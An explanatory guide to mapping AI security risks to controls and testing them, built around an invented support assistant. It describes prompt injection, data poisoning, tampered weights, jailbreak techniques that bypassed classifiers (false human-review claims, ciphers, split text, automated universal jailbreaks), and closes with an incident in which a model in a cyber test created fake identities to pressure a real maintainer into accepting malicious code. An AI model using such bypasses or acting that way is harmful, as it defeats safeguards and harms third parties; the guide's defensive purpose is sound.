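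Suppose a fraudster sent the support company fake requests in March, the company fine-tuned its model on them in June, and a manager noticed odd refunds in September. A mapping with a single "stage" column might record the risk under operation, because the manager noticed it at that stage. The head of customer support would then own the risk, even though the people who prepared the data were the ones who could have stopped it, and would probably ask for a filter on the assistant's replies. The filter might catch some bad refunds, but the model would still have learned from the fake requests, and next year's model would learn from them too if the company reused the archive.

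Google's answers mostly refer to components, such as data storage or input handling, so a company has to translate them into stages. One set of stages comes from RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, part of the *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* by Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026). It has four:

- **Design** covers the choice of algorithms, data, people and computing resources.
- **Develop** covers training, fine-tuning and evaluation.
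- **Deploy** covers the move into real use, including the protection of the weights.
- **Operate** covers monitoring and managing the system while people use it.

The guide deliberately repeats controls across stages. Of its 15 families of controls, 11 appear in all four stages, because the same safeguard must take a different form at each stage and a gap at any of them can undermine the whole system. For example, at the design stage RAND recommends using checksums and digital signatures to verify the training data and model code. At the develop stage, it recommends checking the model code again, along with the test data. The second check adds protection because someone who tampered with the test data could hide the fact that a model was poisoned.

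The repetition makes it harder to forget a stage, but it doesn't show where a control does most good, so it doesn't help a company decide where to spend its money. RAND also ranks the controls within each stage by a weighted sum of the threats they address, but offers the ranking only as a starting point. Some of its links between controls and threats are doubtful. For example, it lists training employees to recognise social engineering as a defence against prompt injection, but the support assistant reads its own e-mail, so an attack can succeed without deceiving an employee.

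### Six risks for the support assistant

The company can now list its risks in a table, using RAND's stages and Google's three questions. The entries are judgements about this invented system.

| Risk | Enters | Shows | Can be reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1.** Poisoned training tickets teach the assistant to grant refunds it shouldn't | Design, Develop | Develop if checks catch it, otherwise Operate | Design, Develop |
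| **R2.** The company builds on a downloaded model that someone has tampered with | Design | Develop if tests catch it, otherwise Operate | Design, Develop |
| **R3.** Someone steals the fine-tuned weights | Develop, Deploy, Operate | Any of these stages, or never | Develop, Deploy, Operate |
| **R4.** The assistant follows instructions hidden in an incoming e-mail | Design | Develop if tests catch it, otherwise Operate | All four |
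| **R5.** The assistant discloses another customer's data | Design, Develop, Deploy | Develop if tests catch it, otherwise Operate | All four |
| **R6.** The assistant pays an unauthorised refund | Deploy | Operate | Design, Deploy, Operate |

R1 and R2 both produce a model that behaves badly, and the company might not be able to tell from the replies alone which risk was the cause. They are separate risks because R1 comes through the company's own archive, while R2 comes from outside, possibly before the company had heard of the model. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend that companies write down and justify their security assumptions about components they cannot see being made. For R2, the company might record the assumption that nobody altered the weights between their release and the download. It could check this against the developer's published checksum, if there is one. It would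 also be assuming that the developer's own training data was clean, which a checksum can't verify.

R3 can arise wherever a copy of the weights is stored. RAND discusses weights under the deploy stage, but the fine-tuned model exists as soon as fine-tuning ends, and it is probably first stored on a developer's test machine. The theft may never be noticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

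R4 arises at the design stage because Google treats prompt injection as inherent in AI models. The company accepts the weakness when it decides to have a language model read strangers' e-mail. Strictly, R4 is also a cause of other risks, since hidden instructions do little damage until the assistant acts on them. It has its own row because it can lead to both R5 and R6, and because some measures address the injection itself.

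R5 could happen in two ways. The assistant might look up the wrong customer's record, which it can do because the company connected it to the records at deployment. Or the model might have memorised personal details from the 50,000 tickets and repeat them without looking anything up. Both could produce an identical reply, but limiting the assistant's access to records would prevent only the first.

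R6 becomes possible when the company connects the refund tool. Google's map calls this risk "rogue actions" and traces it to the point where developers add agents or plugins to a system. An unauthorised refund may result from R1, R2 or R4, or from a mistake with no attacker involved, so stopping every injected e-mail would still leave some bad refunds. The company also can't simply add up the losses from all six rows, because the same refund could appear in several of them.

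### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to start from a list of risks instead of the system. A company could copy the ten entries of the OWASP list into a table and write a sentence about each, but the list doesn't cover the company's refund tool or its test machine, and can't show how one weakness leads to another. For instance, an ordinary software flaw might let an intruder edit the ticket archive, which would result in R1. *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* criticises several earlier studies for not modelling the system properly and for not combining attacks on AI with conventional ones. A list is still useful in step 4, where the analyst can use it to raise questions about a system they have already drawn.

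Analysts also tend to leave out whatever lies outside the live product. They most often omit suppliers, because the company doesn't run suppliers' systems and sees little of them. von der Assen and colleagues recommend including the collection of training data in the diagram, even when the company acquires a trained model and someone else collected the data. If a supplier is on the diagram, analysts will at least give it a row and ask a question about it, even if the answer is only an assumption.

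Test environments are just as easy to forget, although they are easier to inspect. The support company's test machine may hold real tickets, a full copy of the weights and the log of successful tricks, possibly behind weaker passwords than the live system's. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) lists testing among the phases that attackers target most, along with inference (running the finished model), training and data collection. The paper draws 93 threats from ATLAS, from a database of AI incidents and from the research literature. Because 55 of the 93 came from research papers, the finding partly reflects what researchers like to study, but it is reason enough to put the test machine on the diagram.

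Companies also tend to think about risks only once the system is running. MIT's *AI Lifecycle Stages*, an analysis of governance documents, found that they mention risks most often at the deployment and operation stages, and less often at data collection. Google lists training, tuning and evaluation among the places to reduce prompt injection, and RAND recommends simulated attacks before release. But companies are especially likely to treat prompt injection as an operation risk and look for an input filter, because the attack arrives while the assistant is working.

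The design stage may matter even more, because that is when the company decides whether the component that reads e-mail can also ask for refunds. If the company files incoming messages in its internal records, the assistant may also find the fraudster's instructions months later while searching for something else. And if the company fine-tunes its next model on this year's messages, an e-mail that failed as an R4 attack may still cause harm as training data (R1).

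## Linking each risk to controls

The support company must now decide which controls should address each of its six risks. MITRE's SAFE-AI (April 2025) is a good method to study for this step because Kressel and colleagues published the whole mapping, with the control codes, their reasoning and the questions an assessor should ask. SAFE-AI adds AI threats to the process that US federal agencies already use to choose and assess controls, so assessors can mostly keep working as before.

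### How SAFE-AI organises the links

SAFE-AI divides a system into four elements:

- **Environment** is the infrastructure that the system runs on, including networks, computing power and storage.
- **Platform** is the software, including the operating system, the AI software and the application.
- **Model** is the program that turns inputs into outputs, such as predictions or text.
- **Data** is what the organisation uses to train and tune the model.

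For the support assistant, these would be the servers, the software that passes e-mails to the model and runs the refund tool, the fine-tuned model, and the 50,000 tickets. The customer records are harder to classify because the assistant reads them while it works, but they aren't training data. The company would have to treat them as part of the platform or the environment. The elements are only parts of a system, so the company has to add the lifecycle stages itself.

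The core of SAFE-AI is a table with a row for each of 40 threats. Each row has a paragraph describing the threat and four cells, one per element. Each cell lists the SP 800-53 controls that Kressel and colleagues consider relevant to that threat in that element. For example, the row for indirect prompt injection lists six controls under the platform and none under the other three elements. Empty cells are normal because the framework only requires an organisation to address each risk in at least one element.

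A code such as AC-06 combines the abbreviation for a family of controls (AC for access control) with a number. Some codes have a second number for an enhancement, an optional addition to the basic control.

Kressel and colleagues identify 100 controls that AI may affect, of which 81 apply to the platform and only 36 to the model. This is unsurprising, since the platform is the element most like ordinary software. Fifteen of the 100 are not in any of the standard sets that NIST recommends for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. One of these is provenance (SR-04), a record of where a component came from. An organisation that uses only its standard set could therefore lack a control that matters a lot for a downloaded model.

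Each control also comes with interview questions, which differ by element. To check least privilege (AC-06) for the platform, the assessor asks what stops a language model from having too much autonomy; for the data, the assessor asks who can reach the training data and whether anyone has more access than they need. Most of the expected answers are templates with blanks. For example, the organisation fills in only a method and a schedule for model backups, and the assessor must judge whether a monthly backup is good enough.

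The residual-risk column describes in words the risk that would remain with the controls in place. According to the entry for indirect prompt injection, an attacker can plant text in any source the company doesn't control, and nobody can inspect a model's logic as they would ordinary code, so a prompt that looks harmless may still work. This description is more useful than a rating of "medium" because the company can see where to expect trouble.

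### Two rows in full

The "loss of models" row covers an attacker destroying or corrupting a model. It lists ten different controls, several of them under more than one element.

| Code | Control | Meaning | Elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-03 | Access enforcement | The system enforces the rules on who may open or change what | Environment, platform, model |
| AC-05 | Separation of duties | No single person can carry out a sensitive task alone | Platform, model |
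| AC-06 | Least privilege | People and programs get only the access they need | All four |
| AU-02 | Event logging | The system records chosen events, such as someone opening the weights | Platform, model |
| AU-03 | Content of audit records | Each record shows who did what, and when | Model |
| CM-05 | Access restrictions for change | Only approved people can change the system | Platform, model |
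| CM-07 | Least functionality | Administrators switch off features the system doesn't need | Environment, model |
| SC-24 | Fail in a known state | After a failure, the system stops in a condition chosen in advance | Model |
| SC-37 | Out-of-band channels | Sensitive items travel by a separate route from normal traffic | Environment |
| SI-20 | Tainting | Hidden markers help the owner tell whether someone has taken the model | Model |

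Most of these controls limit or record who can access the model, which matches the row's explanation that access control, especially write access, is the main consideration. Tainting fits less well because it helps an owner discover theft but doesn't help with destruction.

The "loss of models" row surprisingly omits system backup (CP-09), although restoring a copy would be the quickest remedy if someone deleted the support company's fine-tuned model. SAFE-AI lists backups in a separate row on the limits of backup capability. The residual-risk note for "loss of models" refers instead to the row on insider threats, which has no backup control either.

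The "data poisoning" row has six controls and an empty platform cell.

| Code | Control | Meaning | Elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-07 | Boundary protection | The organisation monitors and controls traffic at the system's edges | Environment |
| SC-08 | Transmission confidentiality and integrity | Outsiders can't read data in transit or alter it unnoticed | Environment, model, data |
| AC-14 | Permitted actions without identification or authentication | The organisation decides what people may do without logging in | Data |
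| CM-07 | Least functionality | Administrators switch off features the system doesn't need | Data |
| SI-04 | System monitoring | The organisation watches for attacks and unusual activity | Data |
| SI-10 | Information input validation | The system checks inputs before using them | Data |

Some of these controls would help much more than others with R1, the poisoned tickets. Protecting data in transit does almost nothing, because the fraudster's ticket was false when it was written and encryption would not change that. Boundary protection is little better, since the ticket arrives as ordinary customer mail. AC-14 could help if the company kept tickets from unidentified senders out of the training set. Input validation is the most direct defence, if it checks whether a request was genuine as well as whether the file is in the right format.

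An assessor who followed the data-poisoning row exactly would miss the best advice on poisoning. Kressel and colleagues suggest having people build a test set of correct answers, comparing the model's results with it, and tracing any deviation to its source. But this suggestion appears under system monitoring for the *model*, and the data-poisoning row lists system monitoring only under *data*. The questions there are about how the organisation detects false information and how it knows that nobody poisoned the data before it arrived.

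According to the residual-risk note, the reference data for such checks may be incomplete or unrepresentative. If the support company compared new tickets with last year's, and the fraudster was already active then, the fake tickets might look normal.

### When the codes leave out the advice

A third row, "model poisoning", covers attacks that alter a model through its code, parameters, training objective or data. The explanation for this row includes recommendations to control access to models and data, test continually, and record baselines of normal data and model performance so that later changes can be noticed. Yet the row contains only one code, SR-03, in the model column, and its other three cells are empty.

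SR-03 requires an organisation to have a process for finding and fixing weaknesses in its supply chain, and to apply supply-chain controls that it chooses itself. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, reproduces the official wording in *Supply Chain Controls and Processes*. SAFE-AI's question for the model is how the organisation maintains and tracks the chain of custody, the record of who has held the model.

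The support company could answer that question well because it downloaded the model from the developer's site, compared the checksum and recorded the date. An assessor who read only the code would accept that answer and would not ask who can overwrite the weights now, whether anyone tests the model after the first release, or how anyone would notice a change in its behaviour. If an employee replaced the fine-tuned weights on the test machine in August, the download record would still be correct, so checking it would not reveal the replacement.

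The assessor would probably also underestimate the residual risk. According to the note in that column, access controls can't eliminate insider threats, and some attacks may escape even vigilant monitoring and testing. This is the risk that remains after measures that the codes don't include, and much more would remain with SR-03 alone.

However, an assessor who went through all 40 rows of SAFE-AI would find most of the missing controls in other rows. The "loss of models" row includes access control for the model, and the "insider threats" row includes monitoring. The exception is baseline configuration (CM-02), which appears only in the row on AI bias, where its questions cover only whether someone has introduced bias.

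Other rows have the same mismatch. For "loss of data", the explanation recommends access control and a review of backup capacity, but the codes are for security planning, monitoring and the protection of stored information. For "excessive agency", it recommends human approval of every action, but none of the codes is specifically for human approval, and the closest is separation of duties.

NIST's (2026) outline of AI controls suggests what a fuller row might contain. Besides least privilege, it covers monitoring, including automated detection of attempts to poison a model. It also includes a quality-metrics control, SA-15(01), under which an organisation sets acceptable levels for its training data and algorithms and periodically reviews the model against them. That control is the closest match for the testing and performance baselines that SAFE-AI recommends, but it isn't among SAFE-AI's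 100 controls.

The outline has a milder form of the same problem. The monitoring entry covers poisoning, evasion and attempts to extract information, but has only one attack identifier. A company that sorted the controls by identifier could miss some of those attacks.

Before using any published mapping, a company should check that each measure recommended in the explanation for a relevant row has a matching code. This takes a few minutes per row and matters most when the company imports the codes into a spreadsheet or compliance tool, because the explanations are often left out.

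### Controls that two parties share

With some controls, the customer inherits part of the protection from the supplier and has to provide the rest. Kressel and colleagues call these hybrid controls and expect most controls on AI services to be of this kind. The supplier and customer must therefore agree on exactly which part each provides.

Checking a model's signature is a simple example of a control that depends on two organizations. The developer has to sign the model, and the support company has to verify the signature. If either skips its step, the control doesn't work. Similarly, if the company stores its weights with a cloud provider, the provider can encrypt the disks and offer access rules, but only the company can close the account of an employee who has left.

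The usual cloud arrangement has two parties, and CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* argues that this is too simple for systems that combine a model, a platform and agents from different suppliers. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) instead divides a system into five layers and requires exactly one accountable party for each component. One of its examples is very close to the support assistant. A prompt injection gets past the safeguards of a customer-facing chatbot and exposes personal data from a connected database. Four parties are accountable for different things:

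- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The cloud or platform provider answers for keeping its customers' systems apart, which limits how far the damage can spread.
- The application developer answers for input checks and for the access limits that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The organisation using the chatbot answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may reach, and responding to incidents.

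If responsibility for a shared control isn't divided, CoSAI expects the model provider to blame the configuration, the cloud provider to point to its customer, and the application team to cite the model's limitations. An entry such as "Access control: cloud provider and us" leaves room for that dispute. A mapping can address this by splitting the control into parts and giving each part its own row and owner.

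The support company both develops the application and uses the chatbot, so it has at least two of the four roles. Fine-tuning makes the other roles harder to assign. In one of CoSAI's tables, the model provider is accountable for fine-tuning, while the application developer does the work. That arrangement may suit a provider that sells fine-tuning as a service, but it can't work for an open-weight model, whose developer may not know that the support company exists.

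CoSAI's summary of responsibilities under each type of cloud service doesn't settle this either. For companies that run their own models on rented infrastructure, it marks every layer as both customer-owned and provider-managed, even though CoSAI defines the two as mutually exclusive. The support company should assume that it alone is accountable for the fine-tuned model.

Customers are unlikely to care about the division. CoSAI cites a Canadian case in which an airline had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted its policy on bereavement fares.

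The Cloud Security Alliance takes a similar approach with its AI Controls Matrix. Its separate guides to the same controls for different parties include *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) and *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026). Even an accurate audit of a provider could miss the former employee's account. The Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells auditors to confirm that a customer doesn't rely solely on its provider's audits, and to look at how the customer has configured the service.

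### The support assistant's matrix

Suppose the company chooses eight controls. The third column lists the nearest codes from SAFE-AI's list, and the last column shows the stages when each control acts. The table omits the $200 cap and the order check because the company treats them as part of the refund tool.

| Control | What it does | Nearest codes | Acts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C1** Ticket provenance checks | Staff confirm that each training ticket came from a real customer and a real case | SR-04, SI-10 | Design, Develop |
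| **C2** Model signature check | Engineers verify the developer's signature before using the model | SI-07 | Design |
| **C3** Access control and encryption for weights | Only named staff can open or copy the weights | AC-03, SC-28 | Develop, Deploy, Operate |
| **C4** Filtering of incoming text | A filter looks for planted instructions in e-mails | SI-10 | Operate |
| **C5** Retrieval limited to the customer's own records | The search tool returns only the records of the customer who wrote | AC-06 | Operate |
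| **C6** Human approval of refunds | An employee approves each refund before the tool pays | AC-04-09 | Operate |
| **C7** Logging and alerts | The live system records its actions and warns staff of unusual ones | AU-02, SI-04 | Operate |
| **C8** Annual staff training | Employees take a general security course | None | All four |

The matrix shows which risks each control addresses. P means the control prevents or limits the harm, and D means it detects the harm.

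| | R1 Poisoned tickets | R2 Tampered model | R3 Stolen weights | R4 Hidden instructions | R5 Data disclosure | R6 Unauthorised refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C1** | P | | | | | |
| **C2** | | P | | | | |
| **C3** | | | P | | | |
| **C4** | | | | P | | |
| **C5** | | | | P | P | |
| **C6** | | | | P | | P |
| **C7** | | | D | D | D | D |
| **C8** | | | | | | |

C5 and C6 link to R4 because they limit what hidden instructions can achieve, though neither control stops the assistant from following them. An attacker who took over the assistant could search only one customer's records and would still need an employee to approve the payment. These two controls may well be more useful than the filter because they don't depend on recognising an attack.

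### What the counts show

The matrix's 12 links are unevenly spread. R4 has four controls, while R1 and R2 have one each, so a single lapse in the ticket checks would leave R1 with no protection. C7 accounts for four of the links. SAFE-AI has the same pattern on a larger scale. Least privilege appears in 10 of its 40 rows, so an organisation that manages access badly weakens a quarter of them at once.

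Coverage is the share of risks with at least one control, and here it is 6 out of 6. It helps find risks that everyone forgot to address, but full coverage is easy to achieve. C1, C2 and C7 alone would cover all six risks. The company could drop the filter, the limits on retrieval and the approval of refunds and still have full coverage, even though it would see the fraudster's refunds in the log without stopping them.

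A risk also counts as covered when a control addresses only part of it. R5 counts as covered even though C5 does nothing about personal details that the model memorised from the tickets. The company could fix this by splitting R5 into two rows and linking C5 to only one of them.

Another remedy is to grade the links. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* rates how well SP 800-53 meets each of the 243 requirements in the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix. Average coverage is 74.4%, though the ratings are the site's own expert judgements and are less precise than the decimal point suggests. All 243 requirements get at least some coverage, but only 37 get full coverage, so the share that counts as linked drops from 100% to about 15% if a link requires full coverage.

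A stricter count includes only risks that have both prevention and detection. That leaves 4 out of 6, because R1 and R2 have only prevention. C1 and C2 are arguably detection, since they check for tampering that has already happened, but R1 and R2 would then lack prevention and the count would still be 4. Either way, if a poisoned ticket or an altered model got past the first check, no later control in the matrix would detect it. The test set that Kressel and colleagues suggest would help with both risks if the company ran it on each new version of the model.

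Without C7, the matrix would have eight links and coverage would still be 6 out of 6, but the number of risks with both prevention and detection would fall from four to zero.

Even the stricter count does not reflect when each control acts. C7 records what happens in the live system, so it would miss someone copying the weights from the test machine during development. R3 has detection at only one of the three stages where a theft could occur. R4's four controls all act during operation, although the company could also reduce R4 at the other three stages. None of these counts shows whether the controls work, which the company can only learn by testing them.

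C8 has no links. The company may still have good reason to pay for the training, such as a legal requirement or risks outside this system. The empty row could also mean that a risk is missing from the list. For example, if a fraudster could talk an employee into approving a refund, C6 would be weaker than it looks, and training the people who approve refunds would help. CoSAI makes organisations accountable for training staff to override an agent. A general course on passwords and suspicious links wouldn't do that, so the company should change the course before it links C8 to a risk.

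## Testing the controls before release

Each of the 12 links in the matrix is a claim that a control works against a particular risk, and nobody has tested these claims yet. The support company can test them before release by attacking its own controls on the version of the assistant that customers will use. It should test every link, because a control can work against one risk and fail against another. For example, the alerts in C7 might warn staff when someone copies the weights but miss a reply that contains the wrong customer's address.

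### From a row to a test

A test needs a claim that its result could prove wrong. "C4 reduces prompt injection" is too weak, because it would be true of a filter that stopped one e-mail in a thousand. Testers also need to know what access the attacker starts with, which method to use, what to measure and what result counts as a pass. C8 has no links, so it needs no test yet. The plan for the other seven controls might look like this.

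| Control | Claim | Attacker's access | Method | Measure and pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C1** | Staff keep invented tickets out of the training set | Can write to the company as a customer | A colleague plants 40 invented tickets among real ones | Staff find at least 38 |
| **C2** | Engineers reject an altered model | Can replace the file before the download | A colleague swaps in altered copies | Engineers reject every copy |
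| **C3** | Only named staff can copy the weights | Has an ordinary employee's account | Testers try to copy the file from every machine that holds it | No attempt succeeds |
| **C4** | Planted instructions rarely get past the filter and steer the assistant | Can send e-mails and read the replies | Testers send 60 e-mails with planted instructions | The true success rate is below 5%, with 95% confidence |
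| **C5** | A search returns only the writer's own records | Controls every search the assistant makes | Testers ask the search tool directly for other customers' records | No search returns one |
| **C6** | The tool pays nothing without an employee's approval | Controls every request the assistant makes | Testers send requests directly to the refund tool | The tool pays none of them |
| **C7** | Staff hear of unusual activity within an hour | Doesn't know what sets off an alert | Testers copy the weights, plant instructions, disclose a dummy record and request ten refunds | Staff get an alert for each |

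The company relies on C6 when the filter has failed. Its testers should therefore assume that the fraudster controls the assistant completely, and send requests directly to the refund tool. If they tested C6 with ordinary e-mails, they would mostly be measuring the filter.

The search limit and the payment rule are ordinary software that should work the same way every time, so a single failure is a bug to fix. C1 and C4 depend on the judgement of people or of a model and will sometimes fail, so their pass marks are rates. C6 also relies on an employee to approve refunds. Someone who approves 100 a day may stop reading them, so the company needs a second test, in which it mixes fraudulent requests into a normal day's queue.

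The company should set each pass mark before anyone sees a result. A team that finds a 15% failure rate a week before launch can easily persuade itself that 15% was acceptable all along. For C4, a pass mark of zero failures would be unrealistic, since OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak*. The right figure depends on the other controls. A 5% failure rate may be tolerable while an employee approves every refund. If the tool paid automatically, 500 malicious e-mails would yield about 25 refunds at that rate, or up to $5,000.

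### Which tests reach which risks

Code and dependency scanning is the cheapest kind of test. Software checks the company's code and its list of third-party components for known flaws, such as a password left in a script. The company can run it after every change. But a scanner can't predict how a language model will respond to an e-mail, because no line of code determines the response.

In a penetration test, the company hires people to break into its systems as an intruder would. This is the most direct way to test whether someone could steal the weights (R3). SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes how both sides first agree on the targets, the excluded systems, the login details and the conditions for stopping. AI models now do some of this testing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that OpenAI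 uses models to search its own systems for configuration errors and excessive permissions.

An automated attack suite is software that sends a model many hostile inputs and scores the responses. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, by Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), cautions that the attacks must suit the application, so a bank's chatbot should be tested with questions about banking. A general-purpose suite might show that the support assistant refuses to explain how to make explosives, but testers would learn little about how it handles refunds.

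Expert red teamers study one system and look for ways to combine its weaknesses. Srivastava and colleagues describe this work as slow, expensive and somewhat inconsistent, but they cite experience red teaming 100 generative AI products, where automation widened coverage and people remained indispensable.

Government institutes mostly test the models and safeguards of the largest developers, and the support company can't hire one. If it rented a model from one of those developers, it would benefit from the safeguards that testing improved. But it runs downloaded weights on its own machines, without any filters the developer puts around its hosted service.

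The table gives a rough judgement of what each kind of test can reach in this system.

| | R1 Poisoned tickets | R2 Tampered model | R3 Stolen weights | R4 Hidden instructions | R5 Data disclosure | R6 Unauthorised refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and dependency scanning | Part | Part | Part | No | Part | Part |
| Penetration testing | Part | Part | Yes | No | Part | Part |
| Automated attack suites | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
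| Expert red teaming | Part | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government institutes | No | No | No | Part | No | No |

R1 and R2 are the hardest risks to test for. A penetration tester can find out whether an intruder could edit the ticket archive, but can't tell whether a customer's ticket was true. Testing the finished model doesn't help much either, because the testers don't know which phrase would set off a poisoned model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, concluded from a 2025 study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute that poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed. For these two risks, the company must rely mainly on testing C1 and C2 directly.

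### What 60 attempts can show

Suppose the testers send their 60 e-mails, and 9 of them cause the assistant to request a refund. The attack success rate is 9/60, or 15%, but another 60 e-mails might have given 6 successes or 13. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. A common version, the Wilson interval, takes the observed rate *p*, the number of attempts *n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

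(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.15 and *n* = 60, this gives (0.182 ± 0.096) / 1.064, or about 8% to 26%. Even the low end is above the 5% pass mark, so C4 fails.

The rate per attempt also understates the danger, because a fraudster can try again. If each try succeeds 15% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance that ten tries all fail is 0.85^10, or about 20%, so the fraudster succeeds at least once about 80% of the time. The low and high ends of the interval would give about 57% and 95%.

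No successes in 60 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 5%. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *p*) to the power of 60, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. (Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives roughly the same limit.) At a true rate of 4.9%, a fraudster with ten tries would have a 39% chance of getting at least one through. C4 would only just pass with no successes, and a single success would fail it, because the upper limit would rise to nearly 8%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the testers would need about 300 attempts without a success.

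These calculations assume that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Suppose the testers wrote six messages and sent each one ten times, and all nine successes came from one message. The average is still 15%, but that message works 90% of the time, and a fraudster who found it would keep using it. The testers should therefore report results for each message as well as the total. Srivastava and colleagues also warn that a success rate from a single session may not be reproducible, and suggest repeating the run.

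Testers should also set the number of attempts in advance, or at least the rule for stopping. If they stop as soon as the results look good, some filters will pass by luck. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps a test running where the uncertainty is high and stops it once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

Finally, the testers also need to send genuine customer e-mails and count how many the filter blocks, because a filter that blocked every e-mail would get a perfect score on the attack tests. If the filter being tested blocked 10 of 500 genuine e-mails and the company received 1,000 a day, about 20 customers a day would get no answer.

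### Attackers who change their approach

A fixed list of attacks is useful for comparing versions of the assistant, but it's a poor guide to what a determined fraudster could do, because the fraudster can read each reply and adjust the next e-mail. Developers may also tune the filter, deliberately or not, to the attacks on the list.

The research that Srivastava and colleagues review mostly supports this concern. ASTRAL, a system that generates new tests automatically, found substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed test suites did. Another study found that protective filters' performance varied drastically with the style of attack, and that simple filters sometimes matched or beat the most advanced ones on attacks unlike those in their training data. A third reported that some ways of disguising text got past widely used filters up to 100% of the time. That figure is the worst case,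 so it doesn't show that all filters are useless, but a filter's good score on one style of attack is weak evidence of how well it will handle others.

Attackers can also automate the adjusting. In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks (ones that work across many different requests) against the best-defended systems.

The company could therefore test C4 in two ways. It would run the fixed list on every new version. Before each major release, it would also give red teamers two days to send as many e-mails as they liked and let them see which ones the filter stopped. For the second test, the time they took to find a message that works reliably is a better measure than the success rate, which includes all the failed attempts they learned from. UK AISI has found that AI agents can do more when testers let them use more computing power, so a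 red team that uses AI with little computing power will make the filter look stronger than it is.

### What government testers found

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described what two government bodies, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had found in the companies' systems. CAISI is part of NIST and has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

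OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and uses a computer on a person's behalf. The testers first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which an attacker uses planted text to take over an agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

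This case is hard to handle in a risk-to-control mapping, because a company that tested each row separately might have recorded the software flaws as harmless and the hijacking as contained, and both entries would have looked reasonable. The support company should therefore also run some end-to-end tests with every control switched on, starting with an incoming e-mail and ending with an attempted refund.

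UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, and filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes in how it enforced its policies, and further training for its classifiers, the models that detect forbidden content. End-to-end testing was again especially productive, because it uncovered configurations in which harmful content could enter or leave without triggering moderation. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

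Both bodies also tested Anthropic's classifiers, before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several findings:

| Finding | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| Text that falsely claimed a human had already reviewed it could bypass the classifiers | Patched the weakness |
| A universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges so that the usual detection missed them | Redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack |
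| Ciphers and swapped characters disguised harmful requests | Improved detection of disguised content |
| Harmful text split into harmless-looking pieces got through | Made targeted changes to the filters |
| An automated system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards |

The redesign is the most useful example for other companies. A patch for one encoding would have passed a repeat of the same test, but an attacker could have switched to another encoding.

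These are the companies' own accounts, and the only success rate they give is the 50% figure. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the work took place but refers readers to the companies for details. Some of the testing came after release, including the tests that found the ChatGPT Agent flaws, although CAISI had studied that product earlier.

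The testers also had far more access than an ordinary attacker would. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes, versions of its models without some of their guardrails, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also turned off account bans and sometimes individual safeguards. Anthropic let testers see the classifiers' scores during testing. This access makes tests tougher and faster, and it lets testers see which layer failed. The support company could do something similar at little expense by letting its red teamers see the filter's score for each e-mail.

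UK AISI relies on voluntary agreements for access to models before release. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review. The AI minister said in October that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the American centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. A company choosing a model today may therefore find no public test results for it from either body.

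### When the test causes the incident

To test whether models can carry out cyberattacks, UK AISI gives them a simulated network to break into. In July 2026, it ran one such challenge 122 times with seven models. It left internet access on, because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that models took against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

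In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

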